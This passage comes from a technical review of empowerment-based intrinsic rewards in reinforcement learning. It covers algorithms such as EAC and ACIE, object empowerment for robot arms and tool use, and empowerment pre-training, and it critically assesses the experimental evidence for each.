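| Two action-value networks $Q$ | $s, a$ | Return after taking $a$ in $s$ | Yes |
| State-value network $V$ | $s$ | Return from $s$ | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics model $p$ | $s, s'$ | Distribution over the action taken | No |
| Transition model | $s, a$ | Predicted next state | No |

The $Q$ networks learn to predict $\alpha r + \gamma V(s')$. The $V$ network learns to predict

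$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) + \beta f(s,a)\big], \qquad f(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log p(a\mid s,s')\big] - \log\pi(a\mid s),$$

and the policy changes in whichever direction raises the same quantity. Both updates use the smaller of the two $Q$ estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. The term $f$ is the empowerment bonus from the joint objective. SAC has only $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ in its place, so EAC is essentially SAC with the inverse model added and a different weight on the bonus.

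EAC needs the transition model to train $V$. For a stored state $s$, the target is an average over the actions that the current policy would take. The buffer holds only one action from $s$, chosen by some earlier version of the policy, and the state that followed it. When EAC samples a new action, the buffer does not contain the resulting state, which the inverse model needs to score the action, so the transition model predicts it.

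The theory does not strictly require this for the value update. One could move $\beta \log p(a\mid s,s')$ into the target for $Q$, where the stored next state actually followed the stored action, and leave only $-\beta\log\pi$ in the target for $V$. The inverse model would still be a problem, because it should describe the current policy and the buffer mixes many old ones. EAC trains the inverse model on freshly sampled actions and predicted next states. The usual guarantee that a poor inverse model understates control then holds only for the world as the transition model predicts it, and errors in the transition model can make the estimate too high or too low.

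When torques are continuous and the simulator has no noise, the true mutual information is infinite, because an observer with perfect measurements could recover each torque exactly. The estimate stays finite because the inverse network has limited precision, and Leibfried and colleagues also bound how narrow its distributions can become. If the policy varies each torque with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the inverse network recovers it to within 0.01, the bonus is $\log 50 \approx 3.9$ nats per torque, or about 31 nats for a robot with eight torques. A more accurate inverse network would give a larger bonus for the same behaviour, so the bonus depends on the network as well as on the robot's control.

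### Actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment

In ACIE, SAC controls the robot, and an EAC agent with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ learns only from the transitions that SAC collects. The state bonus $b(s)$ comes from the EAC agent's estimates, and SAC learns from $\alpha r + \beta\, b(s)$. ACIE clips the bonus to $[-20, 20]$.

ACIE departs from the theory by learning empowerment and the task at the same time instead of one after the other, so SAC's reward keeps changing during training. The bonus is also least reliable early on, when Leibfried and colleagues expected empowerment to help most.

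One advantage of learning both at once is that the background agent uses no environment steps of its own, so comparing ACIE with SAC by step count is fair. Step counts don't reflect the extra computation, though. If both halves use twin critics, ACIE trains ten networks, while SAC trains four.

### Tasks, baselines and settings

Leibfried and colleagues tested both algorithms on eight standard control tasks, mostly in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In three, the agent balances a pole, balances a double pole, or swings a pendulum upright. The other five are locomotion tasks: Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), HalfCheetah (a running robot in two dimensions), Ant (four legs) and Humanoid. Runs lasted 250,000 steps on the pendulum tasks and 500,000 on the rest, and were repeated with ten random seeds.

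The baselines were SAC, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DDPG is an older off-policy actor-critic method. PPO learns only from recent experience and limits how far the policy moves in each update. All the algorithms used the same network architectures, with two hidden layers of 256 units for policies and critics. The discount factor was 0.99.

EAC and ACIE both used constant weights of $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$ throughout training. Leibfried and colleagues chose these values in initial experiments on the double pendulum and HalfCheetah. This makes the gains they later reported on Hopper, Ant and Humanoid more convincing, because those tasks played no part in the choice.

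If the clipping comes before the multiplication by $\beta$, which is the natural reading, the ACIE bonus is at most 2 per step. The reward just for staying upright is 1 per step in Hopper and 5 in Humanoid, and these become 10 and 50 after multiplication by $\alpha$. On those tasks, the empowerment bonus is therefore small compared with a reward the robot already receives at every step.

### Results by task

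| Task | EAC | ACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Three pendulum tasks | Faster early learning than the baselines | Faster early learning than the baselines |
| Hopper | No consistent lead over DDPG and PPO | Better than SAC alone |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah | Ahead of DDPG and PPO, no reported gain over SAC | No reported gain over SAC |
| Ant | Faster early learning than the baselines | No reported gain over SAC |
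| Humanoid | Ahead of DDPG and PPO, no reported gain over SAC | Better than SAC alone |

DDPG is missing from the Ant comparison. Its return fell to large negative values within the first few episodes and never recovered, which Leibfried and colleagues say matches earlier published runs.

The abstract's claim of "improved initial and competitive final performance" is about right for the baselines as a group. The result is weaker against SAC, the strongest baseline, because EAC does not consistently beat it by the end of training and the ACIE bonus does not always help. No single method is best across the locomotion tasks, since EAC gains on Ant and ACIE gains on Hopper and Humanoid.

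One NeurIPS reviewer of Leibfried and colleagues' paper wrote that empowerment "either seems to add little or even deteriorates the policies found by SAC", but raised the paper's score after looking at the results again. The reviewers as a group recommended acceptance.

### Reading the curves

In their main figure, Leibfried and colleagues average the return over the last 100 episodes at each step and plot the highest value this average has reached so far. This curve can never fall, so an agent that climbs to 3,000 and then collapses to 1,000 looks the same as one that climbs to 3,000 and stays there. The plot therefore favours unstable algorithms. It is a fair way to compare how soon agents first reach a given level, but a poor way to judge final performance. Claims about how training ended should rely on the raw returns, which they plot in a second figure.

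The results appear only as curves, without a table of returns or a statistical test. The shaded bands show one standard error on each side of the average, which is a lenient standard for telling the methods apart. If two bands just touch, the averages are two standard errors apart, and with ten seeds, equally good methods would show a gap that large by chance about one time in six.

The runs are also short, at 500,000 steps. *Meta-SAC* (2020), a later paper on tuning SAC automatically, lists training lengths of 1 million steps for Hopper, 3 million for Ant and Walker2d, and 10 million for Humanoid. Runs of 500,000 steps are adequate for studying early learning, but "final performance" on Humanoid is measured a twentieth of the way through a normal run, and the results don't show whether the empowered agents would eventually have finished ahead of SAC or behind it.

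Another problem with comparing EAC with SAC is that EAC both adds the inverse model and puts much less weight on randomness. SAC normally fixes the weight on entropy at 1 and scales the task reward. Leibfried and colleagues used a reward scale of 10, so SAC's ratio of task reward to entropy is 10 to 1, while EAC's ratio of task reward to empowerment is 100 to 1. Relative to the task reward, the entropy part of EAC's bonus therefore counts for a tenth as much as entropy does in SAC.

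This ratio is known to matter. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) varied the reward scale on several robots and found standard SAC sensitive to it. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, tuned the scale for each task, using 5 for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, and 20 for Humanoid. The baseline used 10 everywhere, so some of EAC's early lead on Ant might come from its lower weight on randomness. I am not confident in this explanation, since SAC's original tuning on Ant favoured more entropy. Running SAC at EAC's ratio would settle the question, but the paper does not include that experiment.

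The ACIE comparison is cleaner because both agents use SAC with the same reward scale, and only one has the empowerment bonus. The gains on Hopper and Humanoid are therefore the paper's best evidence that empowerment itself helped, although only two of the five locomotion tasks showed gains.

The SAC baseline was reasonable on most tasks. Leibfried and colleagues report that after 500,000 steps it was comparable with published results on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The exception was HalfCheetah, where a second reviewer noticed that SAC reached a return of about 4,000, against about 8,000 in the original SAC paper. The reviewer recommended rejection until Leibfried and colleagues had explained such anomalies. They replied that other researchers had also failed to reproduce the higher figure, that a public discussion had traced the problem to different random seeds, and that the comparison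 remains valid if every algorithm uses the same seed settings. This is true of the ranking, but a twofold difference from seeds alone also shows how noisy these returns are.

### Why the gains were uneven

Leibfried and colleagues say the mixed results are not surprising, because a task may give its highest rewards in states with low empowerment. This is possible under the equation, but they did not measure empowerment in the high-reward states of any of the eight tasks, so the explanation is a hypothesis. The small size of the ACIE bonus also counts somewhat against it, since a conflict between empowerment and reward only hurts performance if the bonus is large enough to change which action looks best.

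The results on some of the tasks may have a simpler explanation. With one-step empowerment over the full state, almost any torque detectably changes the joint velocities, whether the robot is running well or lying on its back. The bonus would then be nearly the same everywhere and give the agent little guidance. Clipping would make it even more uniform, because at 3.9 nats per torque, Humanoid's 17 torques would give about 67 nats, far above the limit of 20.

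Errors in the learned models could also be responsible. A reviewer suggested to Leibfried and colleagues that the forward and inverse models might introduce bias and limit an otherwise model-free method, and asked whether they had seen this happen. The published paper does not report a test of this.

Leibfried and colleagues hope that scheduling the weights will improve performance in the long run. The simplest schedule is to anneal $\beta$ to zero, which they did not try. It fits the results fairly well, since the clearest gains came early and the bonus cannot conflict with the task once it is gone. They also suggest, as one of the reviewers did, that empowerment may be more useful to an agent that has to learn several tasks.

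### Later work

No later paper appears to rerun EAC or ACIE, so these remain the results of one group from 2019. The closest work is on recommender systems. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) put the same inverse-model term into SAC's value update and rewarded the agent when simulated users clicked. Removing empowerment lowered performance in VirtualTB, the most complex of their three simulators. They write that they want the agent to seek highly empowered states, but their objective is the joint one, which also rewards varied actions in the current state. They did not test on robot tasks or compare against EAC or ACIE.

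*INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) includes a test that better isolates the effect of empowerment on the policy. The test added an empowerment term to the policy learning of several existing algorithms that learn from images, and changed nothing else. Their performance improved slightly, by roughly as much as in the 2019 results.

Ji and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no stable method for maximising empowerment had yet scaled to large environments. They did not include EAC among the older methods they tested against. The nearest recent counterpart to ACIE is the bonus in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026), which comes from recorded data instead of a second agent learning alongside the first.

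## Empowerment bonuses when task reward is rare

The simulated robots in the 2019 tests earned task reward at almost every step, so an empowerment bonus could add little. A bonus ought to help more when the task reward stays at zero until the agent succeeds. Researchers have tested this on a video game, in grid worlds and on simulated robot arms. Each agent learned from the task reward plus β times a bonus, but the bonuses measured control over different things. The gains look most convincing on the robot arms, where the bonus measured only control over the object in the task.

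### An early attempt on Montezuma's Revenge

*Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation* (Kumar, 2018) added a bonus, weighted by β = 0.1, to the points from *Montezuma's Revenge*. The bonus is an estimate of the mutual information between an action and the state that follows, computed with a forward dynamics model, which predicts that state, and mutual information neural estimation (MINE). The baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action from experience and explores by occasionally acting at random.

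MINE trains a network $T$ that gives each pair of action and next state a score. The training pushes scores up for pairs that really occurred together and down for pairs that the algorithm has shuffled. It uses the bound

$$I(A;S') \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real pairs}}\big[T(a,s')\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\big[e^{T(a,s')}\big].$$

A perfect network would output, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between how often a pair occurs and how often it would occur by chance. Leibfried and colleagues get the same quantity from an inverse dynamics model.

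Kumar reports a significantly higher score than DQN's but does not state how many runs the result comes from. The baseline is also weak, since DQN usually scores at or near zero on this game and an agent that picked up the first key a few times would look much better. The study is preliminary, and other exploration bonuses have long since beaten DQN here by wide margins.

### Keys, doors and two predictors

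Researchers have disagreed about whether seeking control makes an agent explore. Jürgen Schmidhuber objected in 2010 that empowerment methods assumed an accurate model of the world and gave the agent no reason to build one. Salge and colleagues later speculated that maximising empowerment might lead to exploration, because an agent has to model the world well in order to control it. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) took up this disagreement by comparing three agents: a plain advantage actor-critic (A2C), the same agent with a curiosity bonus, and the same agent with a bonus inspired by empowerment.

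The curious agent trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation and reconstructs it. Unfamiliar observations are hard to reconstruct, so the network's loss serves as a novelty bonus. The empowerment-inspired agent has two networks that predict the next observation. One sees only the current observation, the other also sees the action, and the bonus is the difference between their losses:

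$$b_t = \mathcal{L}(s_t \to s_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}\big((s_t,a_t) \to s_{t+1}\big).$$

If knowing the action makes the prediction much better, the action mattered.

This is fairly close to empowerment. Each loss is minus the log of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened, plus a penalty that keeps the network's internal code small. Without the penalties, the bonus is

$$\log\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)},$$

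which by Bayes' rule equals the log ratio from an inverse model. Averaged over the policy's actions, it is one-step effective empowerment, and so a lower bound on potential empowerment. The neural estimate is less tidy. Errors in the network that sees the action lower the bonus, but errors in the other network raise it, so the agent may sometimes earn a bonus merely because one network is behind the other.

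Massari and colleagues' derivation treats the loss as a lower bound on an objective that rewards good prediction, but the loss falls as prediction improves, so it should enter with a minus sign. Correcting the sign makes the bonus a *negative* multiple of the information about the action. The problem seems to be their assumption that both networks share the same internal code, which cancels the improvement in prediction that the bonus measures. The direct argument above doesn't need this assumption.

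Massari and colleagues tested the agents on three grid worlds from the MiniGrid package (four, according to the abstract). Each gave a reward of 1 only for completing the task. In MultiRoom, the agent opens doors to reach a goal in the third room. In DoorKey, it has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. In KeyCorridor, it finds a key behind one door, uses it to open another and picks up a ball. They ran each agent ten times per task and recorded how many frames passed before the average reward over eight episodes first reached 1, or ten million for any run that never reached it.

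| Task | β, empowerment | A2C alone | With curiosity | With empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 0.0001 | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| DoorKey | 0.0001 | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| KeyCorridor | 0.0000125 | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

The empowerment agent needed a tenth of the baseline's frames to solve MultiRoom, and the baseline's average frame count is so high that several of its runs probably never solved the task. However, the curious agent was twice as fast as the empowerment agent. In DoorKey, the empowerment bonus made no detectable difference. A one-step bonus adds little reward for picking up a key, since carrying one adds only the option of dropping it.

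The empowerment agent's lead in KeyCorridor is weak evidence. Massari and colleagues used one-sided tests and chose the direction of each after looking at the learning curves. The comparison with the baseline gave p = 0.041, but a two-sided test would give about 0.08. They also tuned the networks by hand for each task. They conclude that the result is a hint in favour of empowerment as a drive to explore, and the data support little more than that.

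### Counting only the object

Dai and colleagues wanted a robot arm to lift objects when it received no reward for merely approaching or touching them. In Dai, Xu and colleagues (2021), *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, the state has two parts, the robot's own pose and velocity and those of the object. The bonus is the mutual information between the robot's action and the *object's* next state, given the full current state:

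$$I(A_t;S^{\text{obj}}_{t+1}\mid s_t) = H(A_t\mid s_t) - H(A_t\mid S^{\text{obj}}_{t+1}, s_t).$$

The robot's own next position does not appear in it.

Suppose the gripper is 20 centimetres above a box. Nothing the arm does in the next fraction of a second can move the box, so the box's position afterwards gives no information about the action, and the bonus is zero. When the fingers are against the box, some actions push it, some lift it and some leave it alone, so its movement gives some information about the action, and the bonus is positive. If the arm's own position counted as an outcome, an observer could work out the action anywhere in the room, and the bonus for waving in empty air would be as large as the bonus for touching the box.

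The bonus is zero except near contact, so it does not guide the arm to the object on its first approach. The arm has to touch the object by accident, after which the value network assigns credit to the states that led to the contact. The arm is still searching for a rare reward, but an arm that moves at random will bump into a box far more often than it will lift one.

Dai and colleagues had trouble even with this easier search, because early training data contain almost no contact for the empowerment network to learn from. They started with a curiosity bonus, the error of a network that predicts the object's next state, and switched to empowerment later. The weight on curiosity is

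$$w = \tfrac12\big(1 - \tanh(200\,(e - 0.12))\big),$$

where $e$ is the average prediction error, and empowerment gets the weight $1-w$. An object that nobody touches is easy to predict, so $e$ starts low and curiosity dominates. At $e = 0.11$, curiosity has 98% of the weight, and at $e = 0.13$ it has 2%. Nothing in the formula keeps the switch in place, so curiosity would return if the network became good at predicting pushes.

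The agent learned from the task reward plus 0.01 times this mixture, whose two parts were both normalised. When the object was a box, the task reward was 50 times its height in metres above one centimetre, given only while the gripper was centred on the box. Raising the box to 11 centimetres therefore gave a reward of 5 per step, several hundred times the 0.01 that a normalised bonus of around 1 added after weighting. The bonus could influence learning before the first successful lift, but it was too small to compete with the reward for lifting afterwards.

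Dai and colleagues trained the empowerment agent with PPO and compared it with PPO alone, PPO with the curiosity bonus, and PPO with a bonus for disagreement among five prediction networks. A simulated Fetch arm had to lift a box, a cylinder and a sphere, with ten random seeds for each object, and a larger PR2 robot had to lift a box, with eight seeds. PPO alone stayed near zero reward on all three Fetch tasks. The empowerment agent reached higher rewards sooner than the others on all four tasks. Its lead was largest on the cylinder and sphere, which Dai and colleagues think is because control matters more for objects that can roll away. Only the empowerment agent learned to pick up the cylinder directly from above, while the curious agent knocked it over first.

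In a fifth task, the arm had to carry a box to a target position. The comparison method was hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating the box's final position as the goal. It learned much faster at first, but its success rate levelled off at about 0.5, and none of its runs reached 0.6. An arm can reach 0.5 by pushing alone, because half the targets lay on the table. Three of the ten runs with the empowerment bonus reached a success rate of about 1, so the bonus made it possible to solve the task, but not reliably.

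Algorithms that reuse old experience, such as soft actor-critic, have an extra problem because the bonuses in the replay buffer come from older, worse versions of the empowerment network. Dai and colleagues recomputed the bonus each time the algorithm drew a stored transition, and this version needed far fewer samples than PPO on the sphere.

This bonus is effective empowerment, so it falls towards zero once the arm holds an object firmly and always makes the same movement. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) avoids this by computing almost the same quantity for an imaginary agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. The result is a lower bound on potential empowerment over the object. It depends only on the state, so it gives little information about individual actions. For example, an arm next to the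 object still counts as being in control when it is moving away.

Seitzer and colleagues tested how well this measure detected when the arm could affect the object in a pick-and-place task. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.79 for a simple test for physical contact. They also used the measure as an exploration bonus and report large gains in sample efficiency on robot arm tasks over ten seeds.

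### A can, a picker and a broom

Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, among them Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, applied the same restriction to tool use. Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, define *object empowerment* as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of $h$ actions to the state of one chosen object. In their deterministic grid worlds, this is

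$$\mathcal{E}^{h}_{\text{obj}}(s) = \log_2\big(\text{number of places the object can be after } h \text{ actions}\big).$$

This is potential empowerment, so an agent can earn the bonus without behaving randomly.

In the first experiment, a robot in a 10 × 10 grid has to bring a can to a waste bin. It can push the can with its body, or first fetch a picker, a tool that sticks to the can and swings it around in a single step. The reward is −1 per step until the can is in the bin, so it doesn't indicate that the picker is useful. The fastest solution takes 15 steps and uses the picker. Rasheed and colleagues trained A2C without a bonus, with full-state empowerment, and with object empowerment, and counted the episodes each agent needed to get close to the best possible return. The figures are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations.

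| Agent | Horizon | β | Episodes to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C alone | – | – | 37,438 ± 3,462 |
| Full-state empowerment | 5 | 0.09 | 31,003 ± 3,803 |
| Object empowerment | 6 | 0.07 | 28,841 ± 2,420 |

The behaviour the object bonus encourages depends on the horizon. With a one-step horizon, the bonus is 1 bit next to the can and zero everywhere else, so the agent would head for the can and ignore the picker. With six steps, the agent has time to fetch the can with the picker and move it about. The bonus then reaches 4.3 bits next to the picker and 3.6 bits next to the can, so it favours getting the picker first, which is the right order.

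The weights were small enough that the agent still had an incentive to finish quickly. At 7 bits, the highest full-state value on the map of the starting layout, the bonus is 0.63 per step, less than the step penalty of 1. However, the episode counts don't include the computation needed for the bonus, which uses the grid's true dynamics.

In the second experiment, the agent starts with either the picker or a broom, which pushes the can without sticking to it. Beside the can, one-step object empowerment is 3 bits with the picker, because its eight actions put the can in eight different places, but 1 bit with the broom. One-step full-state empowerment is the same for both tools, because it counts the places the tool can reach whether or not the can moves too.

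| Tool | Average object empowerment (3 steps) | Episodes, no bonus | Episodes, object bonus (β = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picker | 0.52 bits | 15,555 | 11,672 |
| Broom | 0.28 bits | 52,872 | 37,658 |

The object bonus reduced the number of episodes needed by 25% with the picker and 29% with the broom. Switching from the broom to the picker reduced it by about 70% on its own. Object empowerment therefore ranked the two tools correctly, though two tools are a small sample. Rasheed and colleagues add that a tool with high object empowerment can still be useless for a task if it moves the object to the wrong places.

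### How much comes from choosing the variables

A designer who restricts empowerment to a can or a box tells the agent which object matters but not what to do with it, so the same bonus would serve for lifting, pushing or stacking. For a robot arm, discovering that the box matters is a large part of the problem. The object bonus therefore resembles a hand-written reward for touching the box, although it also rewards varied and predictable control after contact.

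The Hertfordshire experiment is the only one of the four that compares the two kinds of empowerment directly. Full-state empowerment cut the number of episodes by 17% and object empowerment by 23%, so about three quarters of the gain came without restricting empowerment to the object. The remaining gap is about one and a half standard errors, and the two agents also had different horizons and weights, so the restriction may have had no benefit here. Its benefit could also be larger than this grid could show, because the "full" state contained only the positions of the robot, the tool and the can, all of which matter for the task.

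A robot arm's full state is much less convenient because its joints respond to nearly every action, which is probably why the full-state bonus in ACIE did not help much on several robots. Dai and colleagues did not run their method with full-state empowerment, so it is unclear how much restricting it to the object's state contributed to their gains. Their curiosity and disagreement baselines also predicted only the object's state, so the choice of variables does not explain the method's lead over them. That lead is the best evidence in these experiments for rewarding control over an object rather than surprise about it. Restricting the bonuses to the object's state may explain much of the far larger gap between PPO alone and all the bonuses.

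Dai and colleagues also tried DIAYN (Diversity Is All You Need), which rewards an agent for learning skills that are easy to tell apart. On its own, DIAYN taught the arm to move in five different directions without touching the box. When it was combined with the object bonus, the skills included pushing the box in different directions and lifting it. The test was qualitative, but the result fits the explanation that an agent finds the easiest thing to control, which is usually its own body.

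*Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result with a bonus that doesn't use actions. The bonus is the mutual information between the gripper's position and the object's position, which is high when the two move together. In a pushing task, an agent with only the sparse task reward succeeded 12% of the time. Adding a second reward, for states that reveal which goal the agent is pursuing, raised this to 21%, and adding the gripper-and-object bonus as well raised it to 95%. For pick-and-place, the figures were 4%, 4% and 49%. Because this bonus isn't empowerment, the gain suggests that much of the benefit comes from directing the agent toward the object, whichever measure of dependence is used.

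The restriction also has a practical drawback, because all these methods require knowing which numbers describe the object. Dai and colleagues assume that the robot receives the object's pose, which a simulator provides directly but a camera does not.

### When control leads to exploration, and when it leads to standing still

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested empowerment in grid worlds without choosing an object. The agent starts in a corner behind a narrow exit, and the grid contains walls, lava that ends the episode and ice on which the agent slips. A simple agent that learned a table of transitions and was rewarded only with one-step empowerment stayed at its starting position for all 10,000 steps, so it never died but found nothing.

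This is unsurprising given how empowerment is calculated. The agent can step forward, turn left or turn right, and on dry ground these always have three different results, even when it faces a wall, because a blocked step leaves it facing the same way. Every dry position therefore has an empowerment of 1.58 bits, and no position has more. Untried positions look worse because the agent's initial model treats every outcome as equally likely and so assigns them zero empowerment.

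An agent that sought information about the dynamics explored the most, but it kept returning to the ice, whose randomness it could never learn to predict, and often slid into the lava. Adding the two rewards gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths than either alone. These results come from five runs.

Empowerment did better when the agent could not keep control by standing still. Mantiuk and colleagues trained a second agent, DreamerV3, which learns a world model from images. The agent practised without task reward, then had to find goals in new layouts for task reward alone. Novelty and information gain worked best in deterministic worlds. Empowerment was more effective where walls or balls moved at random, because the agent had to keep moving to stay in control, while the information-seeking agent got stuck watching the random movements. Adding or multiplying empowerment and information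 gain generally worked at least as well as using either alone.

This helps explain why the object bonus works. A full-state bonus gives the agent a comfortable place to stay from the start, a problem that *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, also warns about. An object bonus starts at zero, so the agent has something to gain by moving. The agent can still settle in a comfortable place, but that place is now next to the object, where the task starts.

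For some tasks, no choice of variables is enough. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may or may not ever ring. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a display, or keep the display on and change its digits by pressing buttons. The display gives 1 bit of empowerment at every second step, and inspection gives none. An agent that inspects with probability $s$ earns $(1-s)/2$ bits per step on average, so the best policy for empowerment never inspects. Viteri and colleagues prove this for every horizon and every discount factor below 1.

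Restricting the bonus to the alarm would not help, because the agent cannot influence the alarm and the bonus would be zero everywhere. Bonuses for rare or surprising observations also favour the display, so the problem is not specific to empowerment. The example covers only the policies that maximise each bonus, not what an agent might find by chance during training. Still, if a task depends on a fact that the agent can learn but not control, an empowerment bonus gives the agent no incentive to learn it.

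Dai and colleagues addressed the weakness at the start of training by using curiosity first, which raises the question of when to change the weights. The weights in the four experiments range from 0.0000125 to 0.1 and are not comparable, because each bonus has its own units. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, notes that changing β also takes effect slowly, because the agent must first relearn its value estimates.

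Kobayashi leaves the task reward unchanged and the agent learns from it as usual. At each step, the agent draws several candidate actions from its policy and favours those that score well on empowerment. Changes to the amount of exploration therefore take effect immediately. Kobayashi reports better performance on simulated locomotion, but reward usually arrives regularly in such tasks. If the agent has never received a reward, all the candidates come from an untrained policy, and picking those with the highest empowerment may not be enough to reach a distant goal.

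## Learning empowerment before the task

Most of the agents described so far received an empowerment bonus while they learned the task. If the agent instead learns empowerment in a separate phase first, the later reward can omit the bonus, and the agent is then not rewarded for avoiding a goal in a dead end. However, the first phase helps only if the agent learns something it needs for the task and retains it while learning the task. Four recent methods carry over different things from the first phase: a policy, a model of the environment, a set of subgoals and a representation of the state.

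### Discounted empowerment

In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) carry the pre-trained policy over to the task. They compute the empowerment of every state in advance and train an agent with those values as its only reward. They then fine-tune the agent by continuing to train the same network with task reward in the same environment.

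The first difficulty is choosing the horizon. Suppose an agent can step left, step right or stay put in a corridor of nine cells.

| Horizon | Empowerment, middle cell | Empowerment, end cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.58 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 4 steps | 3.17 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 8 steps | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

With a horizon of eight steps, every cell has the same empowerment, as Salge and colleagues warned would happen at long horizons. Schneider and colleagues found nearly the same result at 32 steps in their own grid. A one-step horizon is not much better, because every cell except the two ends scores 1.58 bits, so an agent cannot use the scores to choose a direction.

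Their solution is to add up empowerment over many horizons and give the longer ones less weight. If $\mathcal{E}_n(s)$ is $n$-step empowerment, *discounted empowerment* is

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\,\mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s),$$

with $\lambda = 0.95$ and $H = 32$, the length of an episode. Unlike the discount factor $\gamma$, $\lambda$ shrinks the contribution of longer horizons to the reward at a single step.

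In the corridor, the middle cell scores 3.6 bits higher than the end cell. All of that difference comes from horizons of one to seven steps, because longer horizons add the same amount to both cells. This probably explains why Schneider and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on $n$ when they used a single horizon, but hardly at all on $\lambda$. The designer still has to set $\lambda$ and $H$, but a poor choice does less harm than a poor choice of $n$.

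### Fine-tuning on a grid

The main environment was a deterministic grid where the agent could move in four directions or wait. Episodes lasted 32 steps, and the goal state gave a reward of 1. Schneider and colleagues tried five learning algorithms, each with and without pre-training. The simplest was REINFORCE, which makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the return that followed. A common addition is a baseline, a learned estimate of the expected return that makes the updates less noisy.

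| Algorithm | Fine-tuning task | Effect of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | One fixed goal per run | Clearly faster learning |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | One fixed goal per run | Clearly faster learning |
| Actor-critic | One fixed goal per run | Faster, but by less |
| PPO | A random goal in each episode | No clear gain or loss |
| DQN | A random goal in each episode | Slightly faster, with a better final result |

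Schneider and colleagues report the gains only as learning curves, without stating how many steps pre-training saved. For the first three algorithms, they fine-tuned on every possible goal with five random seeds, which made 835 runs per algorithm and implies 167 goals.

Pre-training took 16 million steps for REINFORCE, as many as the full fine-tuning run for one goal. If the agent will only have one goal, pre-training doubles the total number of steps. Spread over all 167 goals, it adds only about 96,000 steps per goal. Pre-training is much harder to justify for PPO, because it took 1 million steps, while fine-tuning on all the goals took 1.25 million. When the pre-training steps are counted, the pre-trained PPO agent learned more slowly than one without pre-training.

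Schneider and colleagues suggest that empowerment makes learning less noisy, and that PPO and DQN gain less because they already have other ways to reduce noise. That is possible, but PPO and DQN were also tested on a different task, in which the goal moved every episode. A moving goal is sometimes close to the start, so the agent soon finds some reward to learn from. An agent with one fixed, distant goal has no reward to learn from until it reaches that goal. PPO and DQN may have gained less because their exploration problem was easier.

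The experiments compared this approach only with agents that had no pre-training or had learned a different kind of empowerment policy, so they can't show whether empowerment is a better pre-training signal than others. Mantiuk and colleagues made that comparison and found novelty and information gain more useful than empowerment in deterministic worlds.

Schneider and colleagues also tested REINFORCE on a grid where the agent had a 10% chance of slipping to each side of its intended direction. Pre-training helped there too, but they replaced discounted empowerment with empowerment over five steps, a horizon they chose by hand. They probably did this because the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which they used for the noisy grid, needs much more computation over longer horizons. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about $10^{22}$ sequences of 32 steps. Discounted empowerment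 therefore remains untested with noise. In both grids, they calculated empowerment from the true dynamics, so the agent never had to estimate it.

### What makes a good initial policy

Schneider and colleagues compared pre-training for effective empowerment with pre-training for potential empowerment. For effective empowerment, they ran Blahut–Arimoto in each state and trained the network to imitate the resulting action distributions. For potential empowerment, they trained the agent to reach highly empowered states. Both beat an untrained network, and the policy that sought highly empowered states learned new goals fastest.

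They offer a geometric argument for why empowerment should give a good starting point, which comes from earlier work on skills. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Empowerment satisfies

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \min_{\rho}\,\max_{a}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is a distribution over next states. The best $\rho$ is the one that the capacity-achieving policy produces, so that policy keeps the agent as close as possible to its most distant option. In the dead end on the dry floor, for example, an agent that picks its five actions equally often is 2.32 bits away from always leaving, while the capacity-achieving policy is 1 bit away from both leaving and staying.

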